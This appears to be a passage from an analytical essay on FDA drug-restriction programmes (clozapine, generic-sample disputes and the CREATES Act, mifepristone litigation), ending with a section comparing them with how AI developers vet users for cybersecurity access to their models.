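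The rate of new clozapine starts rose even though the average number of new patients fell, from 154 to 140 a month. It rose only because the number of people in the database who could have started the drug fell much faster, from about 157,000 to 103,000. If the patients who dropped out of the records mostly had milder illness, the rate would have risen even with no change in how doctors prescribed. The study had no comparison group, such as patients starting another antipsychotic, and it did not cover state psychiatric hospitals, where many people first receive clozapine.

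There is still no good published evidence on whether doctors have tested less since the removal or whether severe neutropenia has become more common. Detecting a rise in severe neutropenia would take years with a database of this size. At 140 new patients a month and a first-year risk of 0.4 percent, it would contain about seven new cases a year and, if the same share died as in Finland, one death every eight or nine years. Researchers could find out much sooner whether testing has fallen by counting new patients' blood tests in insurance claims and comparing them with the figures from before 2025.

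### Why removal took so long

In 1997 the FDA had good evidence that late testing prevented few cases, but little evidence on whether the registry was necessary. Every American patient had to take part, and the agency never tried lifting the pharmacy check in a few states first. It learned what happened without full enforcement only because the technology failed.

The FDA then spent years trying to repair the programme. The manufacturers submitted seven assessments after 2015, but neither they nor the FDA could work out how much the REMS had reduced the risk. The 2021 suspension made the problem less urgent, since patients could legally get clozapine without the registry, though some pharmacies and clinics continued to insist on it.

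One of the two kinds of error is also much easier for a regulator to see. If someone died from neutropenia after the FDA had relaxed the rules, the victim and the cause could be identified and people could blame the agency, but a suicide by someone whose doctor never offered clozapine would not appear in any report on the programme. Psychiatric News' *FDA Announces Elimination of Clozapine REMS* credits the change to a long campaign by patients, families and doctors, whose testimony made some of the harm from restricted access visible.

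The FDA also ended other programmes in 2025. One required hospitals that gave CAR-T therapies, which use immune cells to treat cancer, to be certified and to keep a drug on site to treat a dangerous immune reaction. Others were meant to prevent birth defects from several endothelin receptor antagonists, which treat high blood pressure in the lungs and some other conditions.

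## Keeping restrictions from blocking competitors: generic drugs

A programme that restricts who can buy a drug can also keep it from companies that want to copy it. Actelion sold bosentan (Tracleer), another endothelin receptor antagonist, under a REMS. Three generic manufacturers complained that they could not get samples of Actelion's drugs for testing. According to Pharmaceutical Commerce's *FTC files an amicus curiae suit to support generics' claim*, Actelion answered that the FDA required it to limit distribution. It also claimed that even without an FDA requirement, it had a nearly absolute right to refuse a sale.

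Generic manufacturers need samples of the brand drug to show that their version is bioequivalent, meaning that it delivers the same active ingredient into the blood at about the same rate and in the same amount. They do this instead of repeating the brand's clinical trials. Volunteers usually take both versions while researchers compare the drug levels in their blood. In 2018 the FDA's commissioner, Scott Gottlieb, said that this testing typically takes 1,500 to 5,000 units of the brand drug.

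To test its version against an ordinary brand-name drug, a generic company buys samples from a wholesaler. Under a strict REMS, wholesalers can ship only to certified pharmacies or clinics, so the generic company has to ask the brand manufacturer, which stands to lose most of its sales if the test succeeds. (An AI developer that vets its rivals has the same conflict of interest.) Coleman's *Overview*, a presentation by an FDA lawyer, lists ways brand companies reportedly refused. Some argued that the REMS prohibited the sale, some set conditions that generic companies called impossible to meet, and some wrote contracts that limited what wholesalers could sell to competitors.

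### Celgene's refusal to sell samples

Celgene sold thalidomide as Thalomid and lenalidomide as Revlimid, both under strict programmes to prevent birth defects. The generic manufacturer Mylan sued in April 2014, saying that Celgene had stalled its requests for both drugs for years. Mylan asked the court to order Celgene to sell it the drugs at market price and to award damages for lost generic sales, according to FDA Law Blog's *Another REMS Antitrust Lawsuit* (2014).

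Celgene cited safety and liability in its defence. Mark Alles, its former chief executive, told a House committee in 2020 that the company would sell samples to generic manufacturers "once they agreed to our common-sense safety standards and an indemnification process", according to the 340B Report. An indemnification agreement would have made the generic company pay if someone sued Celgene over an injury in the tests. The worry had some basis, since a volunteer who became pregnant during a study of thalidomide could have a severely disabled child, and the family might sue the company that made the capsules.

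The FDA addressed the safety half of this argument with safety determination letters. A generic company could send the agency its study plan, and the FDA would issue a letter if the plan protected volunteers about as well as the REMS protected patients. In the letter, the FDA told the brand company that it could sell samples without violating its REMS. The agency aimed to issue 90 percent of these letters within 60 days, according to Covington's *CREATES Act Becomes Law* (2020). But it could not order companies to sell, and the Commonwealth Fund reports that Celgene kept citing its REMS after the FDA had said that the programme should not stop it from supplying samples.

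It was also unclear whether a refusal broke antitrust law, which generally lets companies choose their customers, even if that hurts a competitor. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces antitrust law, filed a brief in Mylan's case arguing that improperly using a restricted distribution programme to impede generic competition could be illegal (FTC, 2014).

Celgene agreed to pay Mylan $62 million in July 2019, three months before the trial was due, so no court reached a final decision. Fierce Pharma's *Wiping its slate ahead of BMS buy, Celgene to pay $117M* reports that Celgene had also announced a $55 million deal to end a class action by purchasers.

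Investigators for the House Committee on Oversight and Reform's *Drug Pricing Investigation* (2020) later found an internal Celgene document that listed the "prevention of generic encroachment" as a benefit of a REMS. Alles denied that the company had seen the programme as a way to delay generics. *Congressional Investigation Reveals Celgene, Teva Plotted To Keep Drug Prices High* (2020), an article in the newsletter of the health insurance agency Word & Brown, notes that the committee's report added little other evidence of misuse. The document shows that someone at Celgene saw reduced competition as a benefit, but not that Celgene refused to sell for that reason. Stronger evidence is that the company kept citing its REMS after the FDA had told it that the REMS was no obstacle.

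Both patent suits and trouble getting samples kept generic lenalidomide off the market. Under settlements of those suits, generic companies began selling limited quantities in March 2022 and could sell without limits only from early 2026. Purchasers later brought a broader case, with claims about refusal to deal, patents and payments to rivals. A federal judge in New Jersey dismissed their complaint in June 2024, according to *Defendants' Notice of Supplemental Authority in Support of Motion to Dismiss* (2024), which Sanofi filed in its own defence in another case.

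### Stalling the shared programme: buprenorphine

A generic company that got its samples could still face a second delay. Until the end of 2019, the law required brand and generic versions of a drug with ETASU to use a single shared safety system. This spared doctors the trouble they had had with clozapine, when each manufacturer ran its own registry. But the brand company had to negotiate the shared system with its future competitors. Because the generics could not go on sale without that system, the brand company could delay them by negotiating slowly.

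Generic manufacturers accused Reckitt Benckiser of doing this with Suboxone, its combination of buprenorphine and naloxone for opioid addiction. In January 2012 the FDA told the companies to develop a shared programme for the tablets. The generic manufacturers said Reckitt pretended to cooperate while delaying the work. Meanwhile Reckitt was moving patients from the tablets to a newer, separately patented film that dissolves under the tongue. In September 2012 it announced it would withdraw the tablets because small children had swallowed them by accident. It also asked the FDA not to approve generic tablets without child-resistant packaging.

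The FDA rejected that request in February 2013. On the same day it approved two generics and let them use a programme separate from Reckitt's. The law at the time, preserved in the notes to section 505-1, let the FDA waive the requirement for a shared system if the burden of creating one outweighed the benefit, or if a patent or trade secret covered part of the brand's system and the generic company had tried and failed to license it.

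Thirteen months passed between the FDA's instruction and the approvals. Honest negotiation would have taken some of that time, but every month gave Reckitt longer to move patients to the film, for which pharmacists could not simply substitute a generic tablet. A federal judge ruled in 2014 that Reckitt's failure to cooperate on the shared system did not by itself violate antitrust law, but he let claims about the switch to the film continue.

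In 2023 Indivior, which Reckitt had spun off with the drug, agreed to pay $385 million to settle with wholesalers and other direct purchasers, and $102.5 million to settle with a group of states. These sums covered the whole alleged scheme, so they don't show how much of the money was for the stalled talks.

### Jazz's patent on the Xyrem programme

Jazz Pharmaceuticals patented the computer system behind Xyrem's single pharmacy. The patent describes one database that links prescriptions, patients and prescribers. Its first claim includes a search for patients who pay cash, which the system treats as a possible sign of abuse and reports to the doctor.

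In 2014 Jazz added this patent to the Orange Book, the FDA's list of patents on approved drugs. The FDA does not check whether a patent belongs there. Listing a patent is valuable because a competitor must address it when applying for approval. If the owner then sues for infringement, the lawsuit can trigger a presumptive 30-month suspension of the FDA's approval.

Avadel applied in December 2020 to sell a sodium oxybate medicine that patients take once a night, whereas Xyrem patients have to wake up for a second dose. Avadel's proposed REMS used several pharmacies and databases, but the FDA still required the company to respond to Jazz's patent. Jazz sued, and Avadel countersued to have the patent removed from the list. In November 2022 a trial judge ordered Jazz to request its removal.

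The Orange Book is for patents that claim a drug or a method of using it. On appeal, Jazz argued that its patent qualified because doctors could prescribe Xyrem only by following the REMS, which made the distribution system a condition of using the drug. In *Jazz Pharmaceuticals, Inc. v. Avadel CNS Pharmaceuticals, LLC* (2023), Judge Alan Lourie of the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit rejected this argument because the patent claimed computer memories and a processor, which are parts of a system, while a method consists of steps. The court upheld the order on 24 February 2023.

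The court did not decide whether any REMS patents belong in the Orange Book, and it noted that the FDA had never taken an official position. A company whose patent described the same safety checks as a series of steps could still try to list it.

In July 2022 the FDA found Avadel's drug ready for approval apart from the patent, but it did not give final approval until May 2023. The patent therefore delayed approval by about nine months. Winning the case brought approval forward by only a few weeks, because the listing would have stopped blocking it in June 2023 anyway. In October 2025 Jazz agreed to pay Avadel $90 million in a settlement that also covered other patent and antitrust disputes, according to Bloomberg Law's *Avadel, Jazz Settle Patent and Antitrust Disputes Over Lumryz* (2025).

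Generic companies had to wait longer. The FDA approved Hikma's generic Xyrem, the first, in January 2017, but Hikma only started selling a version in 2023. Under a 2017 agreement, it sold an authorised copy through Jazz's restricted distribution system and paid Jazz a royalty, according to PYMNTS. Health plans sued, alleging that Jazz had paid to keep a generic off the market and had unfairly used a single pharmacy to distribute Xyrem. Insurance Journal's *Jazz Pharma to Pay $145 Million to Settle Narcolepsy Drug Antitrust Case* (2025) reports that Jazz settled for $145 million while denying misconduct. Hikma's $50 million brought the total to $195 million, and a judge gave the settlements final approval in October 2025, according to MLex's *Jazz, Hikma, class plaintiffs get final settlement nod in US Xyrem antitrust* (2025).

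### Restrictions that the FDA did not require

A company can restrict a drug's distribution without a REMS. The Pink Sheet reports that one generic manufacturer accused Actelion of doing so with Zavesca, a treatment for a rare inherited disease.

Daraprim became the best-known example. It treats toxoplasmosis, a parasitic infection that can kill people with weak immune systems, and had been sold since the 1950s without special controls. In 2015 Martin Shkreli's company, later called Vyera, bought the American rights and raised the price from less than $20 a tablet to $750. The company took the drug out of ordinary wholesale distribution and got its distributors to agree not to sell to generic manufacturers. It also signed exclusive contracts with suppliers of the active ingredient.

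The FTC and seven states sued. Vyera settled in December 2021 for up to $40 million. The next month a federal judge found that the scheme had delayed generic competition by at least 18 months, ordered Shkreli to pay $64.6 million and banned him from the drug industry for life. An appeals court upheld the ruling in 2024. Vyera had no safety programme to use as a pretext, so its motive was easier to prove than Celgene's.

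When Sandoz first sold clozapine, the FDA required blood tests for patients taking it but did not require Sandoz to tie the drug to its own testing service. The drug and tests together cost about $9,000 a year per patient. State hospitals and Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people with low incomes, had to pay that price or leave patients untreated, even where a hospital could have done the tests more cheaply itself. More than 20 states sued, and Sandoz began selling the drug separately in 1991. Under a settlement with the FTC, it agreed not to tie the two together again and not to withhold information unreasonably from companies that wanted to sell generic clozapine. Patients continued to have the tests, which were a real safety measure, after Sandoz lost its monopoly over them.

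### The CREATES Act

Since 2007, section 505-1 has prohibited companies from using ETASU to "block or delay approval" of a generic. But the Congressional Research Service's *The CREATES Act of 2019 and Lowering Drug Prices* explains that the FDA had no procedure for enforcing the prohibition, and generic companies had no right to sue under it. The first House version of the 2007 law would have made brand companies sell samples at fair market value, and the Senate passed a similar rule in 2012, but neither provision became law, according to a study published by the Association for Accessible Medicines (2014), the generic manufacturers' trade group.

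In December 2019 Congress passed the CREATES Act, short for Creating and Restoring Equal Access to Equivalent Samples. It covers drugs with or without a REMS. For a drug with ETASU, it works as follows:

1. The generic company asks the FDA for a covered product authorisation. If it plans to test the drug in people, it must show that volunteers will have protections comparable to those in the REMS. The FDA has 120 days to authorise the purchase.
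2. The company sends the authorisation and a written request to a named officer of the brand company.
3. The brand company has 31 days to deliver enough of the drug for the tests, at no more than the wholesale list price and with no additional conditions.
4. If it does not deliver, the generic company can sue. A court that rules for the generic company must order the sale and award legal costs.

If the brand company had no legitimate business reason for the delay, the court must also award a sum large enough to deter such refusals, up to the company's revenue from the drug during the delay. Revlimid brought in about $9.7 billion worldwide in 2018, so a six-month delay could have cost Celgene up to $4.8 billion. The $62 million that Celgene paid Mylan equals a little over two days of those sales.

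The act also addresses Celgene's argument about liability, by protecting a brand company from liability for injuries caused by a generic company's failure to handle the samples safely. A brand company sued for withholding samples can still defend itself by proving that it had no stock, that its wholesalers were free to sell the drug and could supply enough, or that the generic company ignored a prompt offer.

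The act also removed the need for a waiver from the shared safety system. A generic company can now use a separate system if it achieves the same level of safety, unless the FDA finds that only a shared one will work. This takes away the brand company's power to stall, but it could bring back duplicate registries. The FDA can limit the number of systems by requiring one generic company to open its programme to the others.

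Brand companies have a fair complaint that the act lets the generic company decide how much of the drug it needs. LSIPR's *CREATES Act unfairly tips the scales to generics* objects that the law sets no explicit limit. The price rule favours the brand, however, because a company can set a very high list price. KFF Health News' *Sky-High Drug Prices Driven by Pharma Profits, House Dems Charge* lists expensive samples among the ways companies deterred competitors. Galafold, which treats Fabry disease, a rare inherited disorder, costs around $315,000 a year for one capsule every other day. At that price, 1,500 capsules would cost about $2.6 million.

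### What the act has changed

Galafold was also the subject of the first lawsuit under the act. Teva sued Amicus, the drug's manufacturer, on 13 July 2021 for not supplying enough of it. DLA Piper's *The Pharmaceutical Corner* (2021) predicted many such cases. Teva dropped its suit once Amicus agreed to provide the capsules, according to Citeline's *Amicus' Acquiescence To Teva's Drug Supply Request Reflects Power Of CREATES Act*. A second case, between Eisai and Newlife, also ended early, after the two companies discussed the request. Because both cases ended without a ruling, it is still unclear how much a generic company can demand.

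The FDA has received many more requests than the courts have. Citeline's *Generic Sample Access Process For REMS-Protected Brands Now Includes Agency Timeline* counts 60 authorisations and two denials since the act passed. The agency's guidance, *How To Obtain a Covered Product Authorization* (2022), was still a draft in May 2026.

The many authorisations and few reported lawsuits suggest that most brand companies now sell when asked, and the threat of a large penalty is a plausible reason. But some generic companies may have given up without suing, and an authorisation does not show that the samples arrived or that a generic reached the market. The FDA used to list the drugs whose samples generic companies had asked it about. FDA's *Access to Product Samples* explains that the agency took the list down because complaints should now go to the brand companies and the courts. Outsiders therefore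 have less information about refusals than before the act.

Having samples of the brand-name drug is often not enough to bring a generic to market. Amicus sued Teva for patent infringement in late 2022, and their settlement bars Teva from selling its generic version of Galafold in the United States until 2037, according to Citeline's *A Sign Of Things To Come*.

### Who paid for the delays

The most widely quoted estimate of the cost comes from the 2014 study for the generic manufacturers' trade group, in which the economist Alex Brill calculated that restricted distribution was costing the United States $5.4 billion a year in lost savings. About a third of this fell on the federal government, mainly through Medicare and Medicaid, and private insurers and patients bore most of the rest. The group's members stood to gain from a new law, and the estimate holds only if nothing else, such as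 a patent, would have kept the generics off the market.

The Congressional Budget Office, which estimates the cost of bills for Congress, expected the CREATES Act to save the federal government just under $4 billion over ten years. Brill's figures imply a much larger federal loss, about $18 billion over the same period, but the budget office counted only what the act would recover. Its estimate is the better guide to how much the right to sue would save taxpayers, but it leaves out savings to private insurers and patients.

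## Restrictions under political and legal dispute: mifepristone

The dispute over mifepristone is about abortion, whereas the companies that used drug restrictions against competitors wanted to protect their sales. Mifepristone blocks progesterone, a hormone that a pregnancy needs to continue. Patients take it with misoprostol, which makes the uterus contract. According to the Guttmacher Institute, a research group that supports abortion rights, medication accounted for 63 percent of American abortions in 2023.

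The FDA has attached special conditions to mifepristone since approving it in 2000, and has loosened them several times. Opponents of abortion have sued to bring the old conditions back, while abortion providers have sued to remove the rest. For many people on both sides, the conditions matter mainly because they make abortion harder or easier to get. But the REMS law requires the FDA to decide on narrower grounds, by weighing the drug's benefits against its medical risks without unduly burdening patients. Both sides therefore argue about safety data, though the FDA has collected little of it.

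### From three visits to none

The table shows the main changes, as described in the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Louisiana's *Memorandum Ruling* (2026) and the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of Medication Abortion* (2026).

| | Latest week of pregnancy | Who may prescribe | Required visits | How patients get the drug | What prescribers must report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
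| 2000 | 7 | Doctors, or people they supervise | Three | In person | Serious events, such as hospital stays and transfusions |
| 2016 | 10 | Also nurse practitioners and similar professionals | One | In person | Deaths |
| 2021 | 10 | As 2016 | None enforced | In person or by post | Deaths |
| 2023 | 10 | As 2016 | None | From a certified prescriber or pharmacy, in person or by post | Deaths |

The first conditions on mifepristone predate the REMS law. In 2011 the FDA turned them into a formal REMS, which changed little for patients. Prescribers still had to certify that they were qualified, patients still signed an agreement form, and only clinics, medical offices and hospitals could dispense the drug.

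Danco, which distributes the brand-name drug, applied for the 2016 changes. The changes also cut the dose of mifepristone from 600 to 200 milligrams and doubled the dose of misoprostol. The FDA said it stopped requiring prescribers to report non-fatal events because more than fifteen years of reports had made the drug's risks well known.

During the pandemic, doctors sued over the remaining in-person visit. In January 2021 the Supreme Court let the FDA keep enforcing the requirement, but in April the agency said it would exercise enforcement discretion. Later that year the FDA concluded that the data supported ending in-person dispensing permanently, and in January 2023 it did so. The same decision let ordinary pharmacies dispense the drug if they became certified, which involves duties they do not have for most medicines. The current REMS, which dates from September 2025, still requires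 prescriber certification, pharmacy certification and the patient agreement form.

Mifepristone has no REMS when it is sold as Korlym, which the FDA approved in 2012 for Cushing's syndrome, a disorder of excess cortisol. Korlym patients take at least 300 milligrams every day, compared with a single 200-milligram dose for an abortion. The FDA weighs benefits and risks separately for each use. It decided that a boxed warning about pregnancy loss was enough for Korlym, because the patients are few and seriously ill and a REMS might have delayed their treatment. That is a reasonable argument for exempting Korlym, but it does not explain why pharmacies must be certified to dispense a single, smaller dose.

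### What the safety studies can show

Canada introduced mifepristone in January 2017 with similar restrictions, but by November it had lifted most of them and let pharmacies dispense the drug on an ordinary prescription. In a 2022 paper in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, Laura Schummers and colleagues used Ontario's health records to compare 195,183 abortions from before the drug was available with 84,032 from after the restrictions were lifted. The share of abortions done by medication rose from 2.2 to 31.4 percent. The rate of severe adverse events went from 0.03 to 0.04 percent and the rate of complications from 0.74 to 0.69 percent, changes small enough to be due to chance.

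Ontario's public insurance covers nearly all residents, so its records should include most complications. The study shows that abortion as a whole did not become more dangerous when almost a third of patients used mifepristone prescribed under ordinary rules. It does not compare restricted with unrestricted mifepristone, because the earlier abortions were mostly surgical. The data also end in March 2020, before remote prescribing became common.

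Ushma Upadhyay and colleagues studied remote prescribing in a 2024 paper in *Nature Medicine*. They followed 6,034 abortions that three American online clinics provided between April 2021 and January 2022. Of these, 97.7 percent were completed without any known further treatment. Serious adverse events followed 0.25 percent, and 1.3 percent led to an emergency department visit.

The main weakness of this evidence is that the researchers lost touch with many patients. The Association of American Physicians and Surgeons' *Medication Abortion Not 'Safer than Tylenol'* (2026), a press release for a critical article by the physician Christina Cirucci, notes that the outcome was unknown for 30 percent of patients who received their care by text message. This makes the exact rate of serious events uncertain, but probably not uncertain enough to hide a common danger. If 30 percent of all the patients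 were missing and serious events were five times as frequent among them, the overall rate would still be below 1 percent. Cirucci also cites a Finnish study in which 20 percent of women had an adverse event after a medication abortion, compared with 5.6 percent after surgery. That difference is a reason to tell patients about both options, but it has no bearing on whether they should collect the drug in person.

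Jamie Bryan Hall and Ryan Anderson of the Ethics and Public Policy Center, a conservative think tank, gave a much higher figure in *The Abortion Pill Harms Women* (2025). They analysed insurance claims for 865,727 mifepristone abortions between 2017 and 2023 and reported that 10.93 percent of patients had a serious adverse event within 45 days. They contrasted this with less than 0.5 percent in clinical trials.

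Critics objected mainly to the definition of "serious". Hall and Anderson counted emergency department visits, follow-up procedures to complete an abortion, and ectopic pregnancies (those outside the uterus), which mifepristone does not cause. They did not name their database, and the report did not go through journal peer review. The ACLU, a civil liberties group that opposes the restrictions, says on its case page *State of Louisiana v. U.S. Food and Drug Administration* that more than 260 researchers have denounced the report. Hall and Anderson defended the events they counted as serious and related to the abortion, and said other researchers could buy similar claims data and repeat the analysis.

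The criticism of the definition is largely right. The FDA's label gives a rate of 2.9 to 4.6 percent for emergency visits, so any rate that includes them will be many times higher than the rate of transfusions or serious infections. Some of those patients need urgent treatment, while others go home after an examination. Undetected ectopic pregnancies are a better argument for an examination before treatment, since a scan might have found them. But the headline figure combines years with and without enforcement of the in-person rule, so it cannot show that the rule prevented anything.

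Researchers have also run a randomised trial of one of the remaining conditions, the patient agreement form, to test whether it teaches patients anything. RAPS's *Mifepristone study highlights need for more transparency, data collection* reports that patients who signed the form before taking a knowledge survey knew no more than patients who took the survey first. Clinics may already explain what the form contains. The form could still be useful as a record of consent, though doctors obtain consent for other treatments without a REMS.

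### Louisiana's case that the rules are too loose

Doctors and medical groups opposed to abortion brought the first major challenge in 2022. In April 2023 a Texas judge suspended the drug's approval. The federal appeals court for the region, the Fifth Circuit, limited the suspension to the changes since 2016, and the Supreme Court then blocked that order too. In June 2024 the justices unanimously ruled that the doctors lacked standing. To have standing, a plaintiff must show a concrete injury that the defendant caused and that a court could remedy. These doctors neither prescribed nor took mifepristone, and their other claims of injury were too speculative. The Court did not decide whether the FDA had good reasons for its changes.

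Louisiana, which bans nearly all abortions, sued in October 2025, claiming injuries of its own. It was joined by Rosalie Markezich, a resident who says her boyfriend at the time used her email address to order the drugs from a doctor in California and then pressured her to take them. The state estimates that mailed mifepristone causes about 1,000 abortions there each month. It also identified $92,000 in Medicaid costs for two women who needed hospital care in 2025. At the rates on the drug's label, 1,000 abortions would lead to 29 to 46 emergency visits, so there were probably more such bills.

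In April 2026 Judge David Joseph of the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Louisiana found that the state had standing and would probably win, but he refused to restore in-person dispensing. The FDA had started its own review, and he thought the agency was better placed than a court to judge whether an in-person visit was medically necessary. He also doubted that an order would keep the drug out of Louisiana, because some states have "shield laws" that protect their doctors from prosecution elsewhere, and these might matter more than the REMS.

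On 1 May the Fifth Circuit suspended the 2023 change while the appeal continued. Writing for the court in *State of Louisiana v. Food & Drug Administration*, Judge Stuart Kyle Duncan (2026) faulted the FDA for relying on the small number of injuries in its national database after it had stopped requiring prescribers to report non-fatal ones. He also faulted it for relying on studies of remote prescribing that it admitted were not enough on their own to establish that posting the drug was safe. Danco replied that manufacturers must still report the injuries they learn of. But Danco has no direct contact with patients, so it learns of few injuries unless a prescriber tells it.

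Those criticisms of the record are strong, but Duncan's account of the FDA's motive is weaker. He called expanding access to abortion an "avowed purpose" of the 2023 REMS and cited an order that President Biden issued in July 2022, after the Supreme Court had ended the constitutional right to abortion. But the FDA had stopped enforcing the visit requirement in April 2021 and had announced before the end of that year that the data supported a permanent change. Biden's order may have made the agency more eager to finish the change, but it cannot have been the original reason for it.

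The manufacturers appealed, and on 14 May the Supreme Court, in *Danco Laboratories, LLC v. Louisiana* (2026), put the Fifth Circuit's order on hold until the appeal and any further review by the justices end. The majority gave no reasons. Justice Clarence Thomas dissented, arguing that the Comstock Act, a nineteenth-century law, makes it a crime to mail abortion drugs. Justice Samuel Alito saw a scheme to defeat state bans, but also pointed out that the Fifth Circuit's order might change nothing for some time, because the FDA could formally restore the visit requirement and again decline to enforce it.

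The FDA has taken the unusual position of opposing Louisiana's challenge without defending its 2023 decision on the merits. In September 2025 the health secretary and the FDA commissioner wrote that there had been a "lack of adequate consideration" behind the earlier REMS approvals. In July 2026 the agency argued in its *Defendants Response Brief* (2026) that Louisiana lacks standing. Law360's *FDA, Drugmakers Urge 5th Circ. To Allow Abortion Pill By Mail* reports that the agency and the manufacturers also warned that restoring the in-person visit would disrupt the review and "threaten chaos".

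A new panel of Fifth Circuit judges heard the appeal on 9 September. They pressed Louisiana on whether it could legally blame the FDA for pills that other people mail, according to *Louisiana presses abortion-pill challenge before Fifth Circuit* (Mckendry, 2026). Law360's *5th Circ. Appears Skeptical Of La. Abortion Pill Suit* also describes tough questions about standing. No decision had been reported by late November. A win for Louisiana would not immediately change access, because the Supreme Court's order would still apply.

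### The providers' case that the rules are too strict

Abortion clinics in Virginia, Kansas and Montana challenged the same 2023 decision over the conditions it kept or added. On 23 July 2026, Judge Robert Ballou ruled for them in federal court in Virginia. According to the O'Neill Institute, a health law centre at Georgetown University, the FDA had defended the three binding conditions partly by saying that it lacked evidence to support removing them. Ballou held that this reversed the burden of proof. Under the REMS law, the FDA must show that a condition is necessary, including why ordinary licensing and consent would not be enough.

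Ballou also criticised the FDA for considering only "objective safety data", which excluded statements from major medical organisations even though these contained information about injuries. He faulted the agency for justifying the conditions by citing a possible rise in the number of patients each provider treated, without explaining how this would make the drug more dangerous or how a signed form would help. He ruled that the FDA had violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection by treating people who prescribe, dispense or take mifepristone more strictly than people who do the same with comparable drugs.

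Ballou sent the decision back to the FDA but left the conditions in force. A federal judge in Hawaii had done much the same in October 2025. The providers' side lost in Washington State in July 2025, when a judge rejected a challenge by 17 states and the District of Columbia, finding that the FDA had reviewed the conditions properly and reached a reasonable conclusion.

### When a state adds its own tier

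In 2024 Louisiana became the first state to put mifepristone and misoprostol in Schedule IV of its own controlled-substance list. Someone who possesses either drug without a valid prescription can go to prison, although the law exempts a pregnant woman who has it for her own use. Pharmacies must record prescriptions in the state's monitoring database.

Neither mifepristone nor misoprostol is addictive, and people do not take them for pleasure, so they would not belong in any schedule under the federal criteria, which concern abuse and dependence. Louisiana scheduled them because scheduling already carried criminal penalties and record-keeping rules. These may help prosecutors when someone obtains the drugs to give to a woman without her consent, but they also apply to hospitals. Doctors use misoprostol to stop heavy bleeding after childbirth, and some in Louisiana have warned that locked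 storage could delay them in an emergency.

Whether a state can be stricter than the FDA is in dispute. In 2024 a federal judge in North Carolina struck down the state's requirement for in-person prescribing and dispensing because it conflicted with the FDA's rules. The judge upheld requirements for an ultrasound and an in-person consultation because they dealt more generally with the health of pregnant patients. The Fourth Circuit heard the appeal on 28 October. *4th Circ. Judge Wary of NC Abortion Drug Law Challenge* (McKay, 2026) reports that one judge cited earlier case law that treats federal rules as a minimum to which states can add. If that view prevails, each state will be able to restrict access to the drug more than the FDA does.

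### Why the FDA lost to both sides

The Fifth Circuit and the Virginia court wanted opposite changes, but they found a similar fault in the FDA's reasoning. The Fifth Circuit said the agency had not shown that patients were safe without the in-person visit, and the Virginia court said it had not shown that patients needed the remaining conditions. The FDA had relied on a lack of data both to remove one safeguard and to keep others. The legal tests do not contradict each other, so the FDA could lose both cases.

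The weakness began in 2016, when the FDA changed several conditions at once. It had studies of the individual changes but none of all of them together. Danco and the FDA argued that the law did not require a study of the exact combination, which is a fair point, since regulators could rarely change anything if it did. The more serious mistake was that the FDA also ended prescribers' duty to report hospital stays and transfusions. Most drugs carry no such duty, but in this case the agency would later have to prove the effects of its changes. If prescribers had kept reporting for a few more years, the FDA would have had figures from before and after 2016, and a baseline for judging the end of the required visit in 2021.

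The FDA also never said what result would end the programme or bring a condition back. It could have announced in 2016 that it would drop the last visit if hospital admissions stayed below a stated rate for three years, and restore an earlier condition if they rose above it. Such a rule would not have persuaded people who oppose abortion on moral grounds to accept the drug, but they would have had to argue about a measured rate, and a later government would have found it harder to change the conditions without new evidence. The FDA had no such rule when it removed the clozapine registry either, but it had medical records and insurance claims to support the decision, and few people wanted the registry back.

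The current review began under political pressure, after a letter from 22 state attorneys general, and opponents of abortion now complain that it is too slow. According to CBS News' *FDA's abortion pill safety review continuing into next year* (2026), the FDA told Judge Joseph in October that it expected to finish a safety study by mid-December and report on it by March 2027. The agency will decide on any new restrictions after that.

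After the November elections, the anti-abortion group Susan B. Anthony Pro-Life America urged Republican senators to delay confirming Heidi Overton as FDA commissioner unless the administration committed to immediately suspending remote prescribing of mifepristone, according to Mother Jones' *Battered by the midterms, abortion foes turn the screws on the GOP* (2026). Overton called the drug "dangerous to women" in 2023. If the FDA tightens the rules in 2027, providers will cite this pressure as evidence that the motive was political, much as Louisiana cites Biden's order.

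The FDA's study may not be designed to settle whether an in-person visit prevents harm. The agency told the court it is using statistical data mining to look for unknown safety concerns in a database of injury and side-effect reports from health networks and insurers. This method can reveal unexpected harms, but to test whether the visit prevents harm, the agency would have to compare patients who received the drug by post with similar patients, at the same stage of pregnancy, who saw a clinician first.

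## How AI developers and governments vet users now

AI developers built their access tiers for cybersecurity in less than a year, whereas the FDA took more than two decades to bring the conditions on mifepristone to their present form. OpenAI began vetting users for cybersecurity work in February 2026, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, followed in April. Both companies now take applications from the public and have already rewritten their rules.

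AI developers and governments vet users because a filter that reads a request cannot easily tell a defender from an attacker. An exploit is a working method of attacking software through a flaw, or vulnerability. A security team may write an exploit to find out whether a flaw in its own system is dangerous, and a criminal could write the same one to break in. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) explains that, for this reason, the Claude models open to everyone block most cybersecurity work, while approved professionals get fewer blocks. A developer can also withhold a whole model from people it has not checked, as OpenAI does with GPT-6 Cyber.

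### From invited partners to open applications

Anthropic at first chose the users of Claude Mythos Preview itself. In April it announced that it would not release the model to the public, because the model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. It offered the model to members of Project Glasswing instead, because it expected similar capabilities to spread soon and wanted defenders to have a head start. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven outside partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and mentions more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic promised participants up to $100 million in usage credits.

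In June Anthropic added about 150 organisations to Project Glasswing, in fields such as power, water and healthcare. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency also received access. Anthropic said at the time that it did not have safeguards good enough for a general release and that, to its knowledge, no other developer did either, so its choice of users was the main protection. In August it made a newer model, Mythos 5, available through its code-scanning product, Claude Security, according to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026).

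On 6 October Anthropic merged Glasswing into its Cyber Verification Program, which until then had loosened the safeguards on less capable Claude models for vetted security teams. The merged programme has three tiers, and Glasswing's members moved into the highest. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) reports that they did not need new approval for the models they already used.

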